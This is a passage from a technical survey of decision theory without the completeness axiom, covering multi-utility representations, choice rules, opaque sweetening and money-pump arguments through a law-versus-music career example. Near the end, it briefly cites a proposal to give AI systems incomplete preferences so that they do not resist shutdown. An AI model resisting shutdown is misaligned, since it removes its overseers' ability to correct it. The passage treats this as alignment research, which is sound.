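If her preferences are incomplete, she weakly prefers one career to another exactly when both functions give it at least as much. So "she weakly prefers L to C" is false, because u₂ gives C more, and "she weakly prefers C to L" is false, because u₁ gives L more. If her preferences are indeterminate, each function is one acceptable way of making them precise. "She prefers L to C" is true on u₁ and false on u₂, so it is neither true nor false. But "she prefers L to C or C to L" is true on both functions, so it is true, and completeness holds. On both readings, she prefers L+ to L and the small-improvement test rules out a tie between L and C. But the test's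 premise that she prefers neither L nor C to the other is true only if her preferences are incomplete.

Broome argued for the indeterminate reading of "better than" using what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. Suppose a lawyer's salary rises from a level at which music is the better career to a level at which law is, and in between there is a zone where it is false that either is better. Near the top of this zone we would expect some unclear cases, where music is definitely not better but law might be. The principle implies that law is better in all of these cases, so the zone would have to end at an exact salary. This is hard to believe, and Broome concluded that there is only indeterminacy.

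In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) defends the principle against Luke Elson's charge that it leads to contradictions if there are borderline cases, but finds it implausible on other grounds. Without the principle, a zone of true gaps in the ranking can have vague boundaries. Both readings then remain available, and sets of utility functions can represent either.

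### One function without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed the first systematic theory that does without it. He thought all the axioms described real people inaccurately, but that completeness was also "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

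Aumann kept transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, he proved that there is still a utility function whose expected value is higher for x than for y whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, and equal whenever she is indifferent. The average of u₁ and u₂ is such a function. It assigns 7 to both L and C, and 8 to both L+ and C+.

The average correctly puts L+ above L and C+ above C. But it also makes L and C equal and puts L+ above C, and our chooser accepts neither comparison. These extra comparisons depend on arbitrary choices of scale. If we double every number in u₂, each function still orders all lotteries as before, but the new average is 9 for L, 10.5 for L+ and 11 for C, so music now ranks above even the better-paid law career. Aumann's function can't show which pairs of options she leaves unranked, but it is still useful,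 because if an option maximises it, she doesn't strictly prefer any other available option.

Aumann (1964) reported in a correction that one of the paper's further theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or if the agent satisfies a stronger continuity axiom.

### A set of functions

A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some options unranked, with x weakly preferred to z exactly when every function gives x at least as high a value as z. With no uncertainty, we can construct such a set for any preorder. For each option y, we define a function that gives x the value 1 if the agent weakly prefers x to y, and 0 otherwise. If she weakly prefers x to z, then by transitivity every function gives x at least as high a value as z. Conversely, suppose every function gives x at least as high a value as z. The function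 defined by z gives z the value 1, so it must also give x the value 1, which means that she weakly prefers x to z.

These zeros and ones don't allow us to calculate expected utilities. For lotteries, the main result is due to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. Their agent satisfies three conditions:

- Her weak preferences are reflexive and transitive.
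- They satisfy independence.
- They are continuous, meaning that if she weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to the matching lottery in another, and both sequences approach a limit, she weakly prefers the first limit to the second.

The theorem states that these conditions hold exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that she weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q if and only if

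p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … ≥ q₁u(x₁) + q₂u(x₂) + … for every u in U.

The outcomes may form any finite set or certain infinite sets, such as all salaries between two limits. For the infinite sets, integrals replace the sums. Theorists call the representation "expected multi-utility".

A proof for finitely many outcomes shows where the set comes from. By independence, whether she weakly prefers p to q depends only on how much probability each outcome gains or loses when we replace q with p. Such a change is an improvement if she weakly prefers the result. By independence, half of an improvement is also an improvement, and by transitivity, so are two improvements in succession. The improvements form a cone, which includes its surface by continuity. For any change outside the cone, there is a plane with that change on one side and the whole cone on the other. Each plane corresponds to a utility function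 that gives every improvement a value of at least zero and that change a negative value. Together, these functions make up U. If her preferences are complete, every change or its reverse is an improvement. The cone then fills at least half of the space, so a single function is enough, as von Neumann and Morgenstern found.

### Comparing gambles with two functions

With u₁ and u₂, our chooser prefers L+ to L and C+ to C but does not rank either law career against either music career. Tossing a coin between L and C doesn't help her. The toss is worth 8 on u₁ and 6 on u₂, so she doesn't rank it against L or C either.

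The two functions also give Aumann's range of probabilities. Suppose a job teaching music is worth 3 on u₁ and 2 on u₂, and debt with no career is worth 0 on both. We offer her a gamble between C and debt.

| Chance of C | Value on u₁ | Value on u₂ | Compared with teaching (3 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.6 | she prefers teaching |
| 25% | 1.5 | 2 | she prefers teaching |
| 40% | 2.4 | 3.2 | gap |
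| 50% | 3 | 4 | she prefers the gamble |
| 60% | 3.6 | 4.8 | she prefers the gamble |

There is a gap at every probability between 25% and 50%, and the two aren't tied at any probability, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can't assign a utility to teaching.

The theorem determines U only up to certain changes. We can multiply a function in U by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include weighted sums and limits of functions already in U, without changing any preference. For example, if U contains u₁ and u₂, adding their average makes no difference. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations expand them into the same larger set.

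Adding a function from outside the larger set does make a difference, though it may show only in the chooser's preferences over lotteries. Let u₃ give L, L+, C and C+ the values 0, 1, 10 and 11. Adding u₃ doesn't change how she ranks the four careers, but it can change how she ranks lotteries over them. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of L or C, and a second gives a 50% chance of L+, a 10% chance of L and a 40% chance of C. The second has the higher value on u₁ (8.9 against 8) and on u₂ (6.1 against 6), but the lower value on u₃ (4.5 against 5). She prefers the second if her set contains only u₁ and u₂, and has a gap if it also contains u₃. Her preferences over lotteries therefore reveal how much more pay would make up for a reduced chance of music.

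Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, asks how much we can say without lotteries. He represents each preference as a trade the agent would accept, such as exchanging L for L+, and collects all the utility functions that give no accepted trade a negative value. For a finite set of options, these functions agree on a comparison exactly when the agent's stated preferences imply it, which linear programming can check. For the four careers, the only conditions are that L+ has at least as much utility as L and C+ at least as much as C, so the collection includes u₁, u₂, u₃ and many others.

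Sets of utility functions can also describe a group. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) gives one set to each member of a society and one to the planner who acts for them. Each reserves judgement between two lotteries when functions in their own set conflict.

Suppose instead that our chooser weakly prefers one career to another whenever u₁ or u₂ gives it at least as high a value. She is then indifferent between L and C and between C and L+, but still prefers L+ to L. Her preferences are complete but intransitive, like those of the person with the sweet tooth. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) places rules like this among theories that weaken transitivity as well as completeness. Leonetti proves a general result for lotteries, assuming only independence and reflexivity. The agent has a family of sets of functions, and weakly prefers p to q exactly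 when each set contains at least one function that gives p at least as high a value as q. The results of the small-improvement test are thus compatible with giving up either completeness or transitivity, and a modeller needs some other reason to choose between them.

### Infinitely many outcomes

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, study the general case, in which the agent ranks anything that can be mixed in the way lotteries can. They use a simpler continuity axiom: if she strictly prefers every mixture of x and y to z, however little x it contains, then she weakly prefers y to z. Every preference that a set of utility functions can represent satisfies this axiom. Together with independence, the axiom guarantees such a representation when the space has at most countably many independent dimensions, but every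 larger space has a preference that satisfies both axioms but cannot be represented this way.

Leonetti finds a similar limit for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, drawn from a larger set of outcomes. The theorem holds if the outcomes can be listed in a sequence, even an endless one. Otherwise it fails for some preferences, even with a stronger continuity axiom. This failure doesn't contradict the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which covers a continuous range of salaries, because their axiom also requires the agent to treat nearby salaries similarly.

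McCarthy and colleagues restore the result for larger spaces with an axiom they call countable domination. It requires a possibly endless list of improvements such that every improvement is at most finitely many times as great as one on the list. The axiom is sufficient for the result but not necessary, and they know of no simple condition that is both.

They also connect the set of functions with Aumann's single one. u₁ alone gives a 50% chance of C the same value as teaching, although our chooser strictly prefers the gamble. In a space with countably many dimensions, we can always choose a set in which every function gives a higher value to whichever option is strictly preferred. Here we could replace u₁ and u₂ with the functions u₁ + u₂/n and u₂ + u₁/n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

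### A set of probabilities

In the examples so far, the agent knows the odds and is undecided about what she wants. Truman Bewley's model, which dates from 1986, describes the opposite situation. The agent has one utility function and a set of probability functions, and she weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + … ≥ P(s₁)u(g(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(g(s₂)) + … for every P in the set.

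Take the version of our chooser who gave C a utility of 1, L 0.7 and teaching 0.4, and who valued law school at 0.56. Suppose that a conservatoire leads to C if she is talented enough, which has probability p, and to teaching if she isn't. The conservatoire is then worth 0.4 + 0.6p. She thinks that p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, so the conservatoire is worth between 0.46 and 0.7, and she doesn't rank it against law school. She still doesn't rank the two if law school's value rises to 0.58, so the small-improvement test detects this gap too. But if a teacher convinces her that p is at least 0.3, the conservatoire is worth at least 0.58, and she prefers it to the original law school.

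Theorists often study such models in a framework that Francis Anscombe and Aumann introduced in 1963. An act assigns to each state a lottery with known odds, like a bet on a horse race whose prize is a spin of a roulette wheel. This lets us separate the two kinds of indecision. If only our chooser's beliefs are imprecise, she ranks every pair of lotteries with known odds. If only her tastes are unsettled, she doesn't rank L against C. But when she thinks a recession has a probability of one half, she is still indifferent between an even chance of L or C and an act that leads to L in a recession and to C otherwise.

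Now suppose that she is undecided about both her probabilities and her utilities, and that her probabilities for a recession range from 0.3 to 0.6. No lottery between L and C is at least as good as the act. Since u₁ favours L, the lottery would have to give L a probability of at least 0.6, and since u₂ favours C, it would have to give L a probability of at most 0.3. Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella proved in 2012 that an agent whose preferences satisfy independence, continuity and a limited form of completeness can be undecided in only one of these ways, with either one utility function and a set of probabilities or one probability function and a set of utilities.

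Representing an agent with both kinds of incompleteness requires a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, develops a version for physics, in which the second member of each pair is a quantum state. He points out a difficulty that also arises in choosing between careers. Suppose that two functions represent our chooser's preferences, and that one favours L in a recession and C otherwise, while the other does the reverse. She then doesn't rank L against C in either state, so her preferences look the same in both. But each function treats the two states differently, so neither function can be split into a probability for each state and a single utility for each career. An axiom that holds for the agent's preferences as a whole may therefore fail for the individual functions,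 so Duarte has to impose the stronger condition on the functions directly.

### How continuity can bring completeness back

Some combinations of continuity axioms exclude gaps altogether, although the axioms usually look like technical conveniences. David Schmeidler proved the best-known result of this kind in 1971. His theorem applies when the options form a connected space, as lotteries do, and it uses two conditions. The first is that weak preference is preserved in the limit, so if our chooser weakly prefers each gamble in a sequence to teaching, she also weakly prefers the gamble that the sequence approaches. The second is that strict preference is preserved under small changes, so if she strictly prefers a gamble to teaching, she also strictly prefers every gamble that is similar enough. Schmeidler showed that a preorder is complete if it meets both conditions, for comparisons in either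 direction, and includes at least one strict preference.

The gamble between C and debt shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the chance of C starts at 60%, where our chooser prefers the gamble to teaching, and gradually falls until she no longer ranks the two. Since weak preference is preserved in the limit, there is a lowest chance at which she still weakly prefers the gamble, here 50%. If she strictly preferred it at 50%, the other condition would require her to prefer it at slightly lower chances too, so 50% would not be the lowest. To satisfy both conditions, she would have to find the gamble at 50% exactly as good as teaching. But at 50% the gamble is worth 3 on u₁ and 4 on u₂, while teaching is worth 3 and 2, so she strictly prefers the gamble. At 49% she does not prefer it even weakly. Her preferences therefore satisfy the condition on weak preference and violate the one on strict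 preference.

In 2011 Juan Dubra gave a version for lotteries that is easier to apply. Assume independence and at least one strict preference. Then any two of the following imply the third:

- completeness
- the closed form of continuity, which requires that if she weakly prefers mixtures of p and q to r, she also weakly prefers the mixture that they approach
- the Archimedean axiom, which requires that if she strictly prefers p to q, she still does after we mix a small enough chance of any third lottery into p.

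An expected multi-utility representation guarantees the closed form of continuity, so an agent with gaps in its preferences must violate the Archimedean axiom. Özgür Evren makes the opposite choice and bases his theory on a continuity axiom for strict preference. McCarthy and colleagues describe this theory as essentially incompatible with their own approach. A preference that satisfies independence, their axiom and Evren's either is complete or contains no strict preferences.

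In our example, the choice between the axioms affects only borderline gambles, such as the one with exactly a 50% chance of C, and no experiment could measure a preference that finely. It would be odd if that choice settled whether a person must rank law against music. The theorems are better read as a warning that a modeller who adopts both kinds of continuity for convenience has already assumed completeness.

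## Choosing between options that are not ranked

A set of utility functions shows which careers our chooser ranks, but she still has to decide between the ones she doesn't. A model of her choices therefore needs a decision rule as well as a ranking. To compare the main candidate rules, suppose she could also manage an orchestra (M), which offers more security than playing in one and more music than practising law.

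| | L | L+ | C | C+ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| u₂ | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

She doesn't rank M against L or against C.

### Four choice rules

The most permissive rule is maximality, which allows her to choose an option unless she strictly prefers something else on the menu. She may choose any option from the menu of L, C and M. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, find it very plausible that rationality requires at least maximality when outcomes are certain.

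A stricter rule, which we call admissibility, allows an option only if it has the highest value on at least one function in her set. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a version in 1952, and the philosopher Isaac Levi defended another in 1986. L is best on u₁ and C on u₂, but M is best on neither, so admissibility excludes M.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) finds this kind of exclusion implausible. If she may choose M when L is the only alternative, and also when C is, it is unclear why she may not choose it when both are available. One possible reason is that she could then toss a coin between L and C. The toss is worth 8 on u₁ and 6 on u₂, so she strictly prefers it to M. But this preference is puzzling, because the toss can only give her L or C, and she prefers neither to M.

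Admissibility also depends on how the modeller writes down the set. If M were worth 8 on u₁ and 7 on u₂, it would still be best on neither, but on the average of the two functions it would be worth 7.5, and L and C only 7 each. Adding that average to the set would make M admissible without changing any of her preferences. A modeller who uses this rule should therefore include all the weighted averages. With its original values of 7 and 5, M is not best on any of them.

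Bewley's model of choice under uncertainty uses a rule of inertia, by which an agent keeps the status quo unless she strictly prefers an alternative. If our chooser already practises law at ordinary pay, she turns down both C and C+. If she is already a clarinettist, she turns down both L and L+. Her choice depends on where she starts as well as on her preferences and the menu. But if she teaches music, a job worth 3 on u₁ and 2 on u₂, she strictly prefers both L and C to her present job, and the rule doesn't determine which she takes.

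Maximality, by contrast, would let her exchange L+ for C and then C for L, which is how money pumps against incomplete preferences begin. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a sequence of choices.

She might also choose nothing. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, studies an agent who takes an option only if she weakly prefers it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there. For finitely many options, Gerasimou proves that some preorder explains an agent's choices in this way exactly when they meet four conditions:

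- She takes any option that is offered alone.
- If she chooses x and rejects y from one menu, she never chooses y from a menu that contains x.
- If she chooses x from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- If she chooses x from a menu that contains y, and chooses y from another menu, she chooses x when the two menus are combined.

Here is how the four rules apply to three menus.

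| Menu | Maximality | Admissibility | Inertia, starting from L | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, C | L or C | L or C | L | nothing |
| L, L+, C | L+ or C | L+ or C | L+ | nothing |
| L, C, M | L, C or M | L or C | L | nothing |

Deferral differs from inertia because it leaves the agent without any of the options. Someone who keeps an existing insurance policy has chosen a policy, while an uninsured person who can't decide between two remains uninsured. The agent's choices are consistent whenever she makes one, but she may end up with nothing even though she would gladly have taken either option if it were the only one available. Gerasimou suggests that people may accept this to avoid blaming themselves later for a bad choice. That is understandable when choosing a book, but someone choosing a career can't defer the decision forever.

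### Opaque sweetening

Risk creates a further problem, which Hare (2010) introduced in *Take the sugar*. In a version for our chooser, a coin toss determines which of two sealed envelopes contains an offer of L and which an offer of C. Someone then adds a raise to the offer in one envelope without looking inside.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain envelope | L | C | 8 | 6 |
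| Sweetened envelope | C+ | L+ | 9 | 7 |

However the coin lands, she doesn't rank the two offers. But the sweetened envelope has an expected value one point higher on both functions. If she compares lotteries by their expected values on every function, she strictly prefers that envelope, and both maximality and admissibility require her to take it. The dispute is over whether rationality requires that preference.

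Hare gave two arguments that she must take the sweetened envelope. First, the raise is a reason to take it, and she has no reason to take the plain one, since each envelope is equally likely to contain either career. Second, if there were only one envelope, containing L or C, and she could take it with or without the raise, she should obviously take the raise. This choice offers the same chances of the same careers as the original one, so if nothing else matters, she must take the sweetened envelope there too.

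In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody sets out the assumptions behind this verdict. A swapped envelope, containing C on heads and L on tails, would offer the same chances as the plain one, so she should be indifferent between them. The sweetened envelope is better than the swapped one on heads (C+ against C) and on tails (L+ against L), so she should prefer it to the swapped one and, by transitivity, to the plain one. The contentious step is the indifference between the plain and swapped envelopes, because someone who thinks it matters which offers occur together in each state will reject it.

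Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, try to derive that indifference from cases with no gaps. Debt with no career is worse than L and worse than C in every way our chooser cares about. If a fair coin gives her either L or debt, it shouldn't matter to her whether heads gives L or debt, and the same holds for C and debt. The next case has three equally likely states.

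| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | L | C | debt |
| Lottery 2 | debt | C | L |
| Lottery 3 | C | debt | L |
| Lottery 4 | C | L | debt |

Each lottery differs from the one above it only by swapping debt and a career between two states. She is indifferent between neighbouring lotteries by the sure-thing principle, and therefore between lotteries 1 and 4 by transitivity. Lotteries 1 and 4 both give debt in state 3, so we can ignore that state, again by the sure-thing principle. She must then be indifferent between getting L in state 1 with C in state 2 and getting the reverse, as the argument about the swapped envelope requires. A critic would have to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the apparently harmless claim about debt.

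Stochastic dominance, which Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends for incomplete preferences, also gives this verdict. One lottery stochastically dominates another if we can pair equal chances in the two so that the first lottery's outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in some. Here we pair L+ with L and C+ with C.

### The case for taking either envelope

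Bales and colleagues answer that she may take either envelope. Under their principle, Competitiveness, an option is permissible if there is no state in which she prefers another option's outcome. The plain envelope meets this condition because she doesn't prefer C+ to L or L+ to C. Hare gave a related argument for this view. If she could look inside both envelopes, she would have no preference between them. She already knows this, so it seems permissible for her to have no preference now.

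Bales and colleagues object to the argument from the raise with the example of a charity that offers you two boxes. A coin decides which box gets a voucher for a shop selling suits and which gets a voucher for casual clothes. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the suit-shop voucher goes in the right-hand box, and the charity adds a suit to each box. You would much rather have a suit and the casual voucher than anything else on offer, and only the left-hand box can contain both. Item by item, the boxes offer equal chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand one offers a dollar. But you should clearly take the left-hand box. They conclude that reasons attach to whole outcomes, so we can't count the raise separately. This is correct as a general warning, but the raise adds one point to either career on both of our chooser's functions, so we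 can count it separately in her case.

They also argue that the comparison with one envelope is misleading. With one envelope, the raise improves her outcome in every state, so she should take it even if the coin is biased. With two envelopes, they point out, a biased coin can remove the requirement to choose the sweetened one. On u₁ and u₂, she prefers the sweetened envelope only if the chance of heads is between 37.5% and 62.5%. But this seems reasonable, because if heads is very likely, the plain envelope almost certainly contains L and the sweetened one C+, so her choice is much like the original one between careers.

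The argument about looking inside the envelopes also has a problem. Francis and Gustafsson consider two lotteries, one that gives L+ on heads and L on tails, and another that does the reverse. The chooser knows she will prefer one of them once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent until then. She therefore can't always adopt the attitudes she would have with full information, and a defender of the argument has to explain why she may do so when full information would leave her with no preference.

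Lederman adds an objection that I find hard to answer.

 It concerns Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She values every extra marble equally and every extra matchstick equally, and she is neutral about risk. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is therefore exactly as good to her as no change. But she doesn't rank gaining four of one item and losing two of the other against keeping what she has. Compare two games:

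| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchstick game | lose 4 matchsticks | gain 4 matchsticks | no change |
| Marble game | lose 2 marbles | gain 4 marbles | gain 1 marble |

Mira should prefer the marble game, since she prefers an extra marble to no change. Yet compared with the matchstick game, it leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles on heads, and four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks on tails. In neither case does she prefer the marble game's outcome. Competitiveness therefore permits her to choose the matchstick game, although each game involves only one item and she can value each without difficulty. This is a good reason to reject Competitiveness.

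### Negative Dominance

Someone who rejects Competitiveness may still think that a preference for a gamble must come from a preference for something it could yield. Lederman (2023) calls this principle Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*: if an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, she strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Our chooser can satisfy it while preferring the sweetened envelope, which might yield L+, to the plain one, which might yield L. But she violates it if she prefers a coin toss between L and C to M.

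When preferences are complete, the principle is hard to deny. If no outcome of lottery A is better than any outcome of lottery B, then every outcome of B is at least as good as every outcome of A, so nobody should prefer A. When preferences have gaps, the principle conflicts with independence, as the example below shows. In it, (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles, (0, 0) means no change, and all chances are equal.

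1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and a coin flip between (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and between (0, 0) and a coin flip between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and a lottery over all four of these outcomes.
3. Improve the lottery by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She now strictly prefers it to (0, 0).
4. Regroup the outcomes. A coin flip between (−4, 4) and (0, 4) is as good as (−2, 4), and one between (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2), because only one item varies in each.
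5. By independence, the improved lottery is as good as a coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). She therefore strictly prefers that coin flip to (0, 0).

But she prefers neither (−2, 4) nor (4, −2) to (0, 0), so she violates Negative Dominance. Lederman also proves versions of the result that allow diminishing value and some kinds of risk aversion, and versions in which a large enough gain of one item makes up for a loss of the other.

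Lederman also develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance. In this theory, a lottery is as good as its average if the agent ranks every pair of its possible outcomes. So Mira prefers a coin flip between (4, 4) and (−2, −2), which averages (1, 1), to no change. The coin flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) has the same average, but she doesn't rank its outcomes, so she needn't prefer it to no change.

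The theory gives up independence except where the agent ranks all the outcomes involved. In the version that Lederman uses to prove consistency, steps 2 and 5 both fail, although blocking either would be enough. Whether a theory this strong could keep step 2 is an open question. The theory also gives up representation by expected values on a set of utility functions, since any such representation satisfies independence. Lederman has found no simple formula to replace it. Allais's paradox does little to explain the failures, because theories inspired by it appeal to attitudes to risk, and Mira is neutral about risk.

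Francis and Gustafsson would rather give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a job with a choice of packages.

| Package | Salary | Days of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $160,000 | 35 |
| Mystery, heads | $100,000 | 55 |
| Mystery, tails | $200,000 | 5 |

The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the plain one. She might do so without preferring it to either package the mystery could turn out to be. On their view, her preference comes from what she cares about in the outcomes, money and free time, and needn't depend on an overall ranking of those outcomes. Lederman is undecided, but would like a better explanation of why an agent who cares about gambles only for their prizes must prefer a gamble when she prefers none of its prizes.

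There is an explanation if our chooser's preferences are indeterminate instead of incomplete. On u₁ she prefers L to M, and on u₂ she prefers C to M. So on each function she prefers one of the coin toss's outcomes to M, and Negative Dominance holds, although there is no fact about which outcome she prefers. Lederman sketches a similar explanation in terms of what is determinately better for a person. This kind of explanation doesn't help those who think that her preferences really have gaps, and they still have to choose between Negative Dominance and independence.

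## Testing completeness with money pumps

Maximality lets our chooser take either of two careers that she doesn't rank. This can go wrong over a series of choices, even though it seems harmless in a single one. Suppose she has an offer of the better-paid law career, L+, and knows she will have two chances to exchange what she holds.

```
First offer:   keep L+  ->  she ends with L+
               take C   ->  Second offer:   keep C  ->  she ends with C

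take L  ->  she ends with L
```

She doesn't rank C against L+, so she may trade L+ for C. She doesn't rank L against C either, so she may then trade C for L. But she strictly prefers L+ to L, and she could have kept L+ by refusing to trade. This is a money pump, a sequence of choices, each allowed by her preferences, that leaves her with something worse than she could have had. If gaps in their preferences expose people to such losses, that is a reason to treat completeness as a requirement of rationality.

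### Allowing a loss and forcing one

*Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends completeness, calls this pump non-forcing, because her preferences allow the loss but don't require it. She could keep L+ at the first offer or C at the second. A trader who hoped to profit from her might only exchange his C for her L+, which needn't benefit him.

Someone whose strict preferences form a cycle is in more trouble. In a version of a 1955 example, a candidate can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant because of the prestige, but assistant to full because the difference in pay is larger. A dean who charges $20 for each exchange can move him from full to assistant, to associate and back to full, at a total cost to him of $60.

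If the candidate knows that there will be only three offers, he can protect himself. He sees that accepting the second would lead him to accept the third and end up where he started, so he stops after the first. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore changes the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and the dean makes these offers in turn, stopping if he accepts one:

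1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Take the associate professorship.
3. Take the assistant professorship.

At the third offer, he would take the assistant professorship, because he prefers it to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. So at the first offer, he can either pay $20 for the full professorship or end up with the associate one. If he prefers full to associate by more than $20, he pays, although he could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers. He has a strict preference at every step, so this pump is forcing.

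### Gustafsson's argument

To construct a forcing pump against gaps, Gustafsson needs a rule for choices that the agent's preferences leave open. He derives one from four premises about the first pump:

- Avoidable loss is irrational. Someone who exchanges L+ for C and then C for L, knowing both offers in advance, violates a requirement of rationality.
- An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences were irrational to begin with.
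- Past choices don't matter. Whether it is rational to choose an option depends only on what the agent can still get.
- Actual future choices don't matter. Whether a choice is rational now may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what she in fact does later.

Suppose our chooser ends with L. By the first two premises, one of her choices was irrational. Her second choice wasn't irrational, because L+ was no longer available and she doesn't prefer C to L. So her mistake was to give up L+, and by the fourth premise this was a mistake even if she later keeps C.

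Under the resulting precautionary rule, she must take what she can have now if continuing could leave her with a worse version of it and the alternative at that later point is no better than the worse version. This protects her from the first pump, but Gustafsson has another that exploits her precaution. Let L++ be a law career with two raises, which she also doesn't rank against C or C+. She starts with L++ and receives up to four offers.

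| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | she ends with L+ | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | she ends with L | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | she ends with C+ | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | she ends with C | she keeps L++ |

She reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, she might take C or keep L++, since she doesn't rank them.
- At offer 3, declining might leave her with C, which is worse than C+, and could not lead to anything better than C+. Precaution requires her to accept.
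- At offer 2, she expects to get C+ if she declines. She doesn't rank C+ against L, so she might do either.
- At offer 1, declining might therefore leave her with L, which is worse than L+, or with C+, which is no better. Precaution requires her to accept.

She ends with L+, although she could have kept L++ by declining everything. To attribute this loss to her gaps, Gustafsson also assumes that she should reason backwards in this way, that a gap remains when either option is made slightly worse, and that the situation is possible. The final premise is that preferences are irrational if they would force an otherwise rational agent into an avoidable loss in some possible situation, even one that never arises.

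Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so they depend on this argument. Without it, the book establishes only that strict preferences should not form cycles.

The rule of precaution is hard to accept for someone whose preferences really have gaps. On the utility functions from earlier, L++ is worth 12 on u₁ and 6 on u₂. If our chooser declines offer 3 and has a probability p of keeping L++, her prospects are worth 6 + 6p on u₁ and 8 − 2p on u₂. C+ is worth 7 and 9, so she strictly prefers to accept it only if p is at most one sixth. Above that, she neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good. Precaution still requires her to accept because declining could lead to C, even if she is certain that she would keep L++.

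Gustafsson accepts this consequence. He answers that his premises don't mention what the agent expects, so an objector has to reject one of them. He says the premise at issue is the one about past choices.

### Three replies

The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that intransitive choices can be rational for an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose we record only what our chooser picks from each pair, and she takes C over L+, L over C, and L+ over L. Her choices form a cycle like the candidate's, but her judgements don't, because two of the three choices were between options she doesn't rank. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) credits Mandler, along with Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok, with establishing that incomplete preferences can be coherent in principle even when strict preferences form a cycle. But being coherent doesn't make an agent safe from loss. If the cycle is in the agent's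 judgements, the dean's offers work against it whether or not it also has gaps. If the cycle is only in its choices, the agent can avoid a loss, but it still needs a way to do so.

Elliott Thornley, who has proposed building gaps into AI systems' preferences so that they don't resist being switched off, suggests that an agent can avoid such losses by never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In the first pump, our chooser may exchange L+ for C, but must then refuse L. Refusing L doesn't leave her worse off by her own standards, since she doesn't prefer L to C.

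The rule also blocks the pump with four offers. After declining L+, she can't take L, and if she also declines C+, she can't take C. Declining the first offer therefore leads to L++ or C+. L++ is better than L+ and C+ isn't worse, so even precaution is now a reason to decline.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes a far-sighted agent act against them. Suppose the agent turns down X to choose later between Y and Z. Since it looks ahead, it does this only if at least one of them is not worse than X. Suppose also that Y is worse than X, so the rule requires Z. If the agent strictly preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned X down.

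The rule doesn't prevent every missed opportunity. If our chooser holds L and can exchange it for C and then C for L+, she might keep L. She has followed the rule, because she has refused only C, but she has missed L+. To avoid this, she needs to consider the options a trade would lead to as well as those she has already refused.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule that does both, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first removes every available plan that is strictly worse than another, then every plan that is exactly as good as one it has removed. It may follow any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than another available plan at an earlier point. In the first pump, the rule forbids a plan that ends with L, both at the start and after L+ is no longer available.

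Petersen's main results concern agents whose weak preferences contain no cycle with a strict step in it, a weaker condition than transitivity:

- When outcomes are certain, no pump can force such an agent into a loss, even if it never looks ahead.
- If the agent plans ahead and follows the new rule, it ends only with outcomes that were acceptable at the start. This excludes losses that its preferences merely allow.
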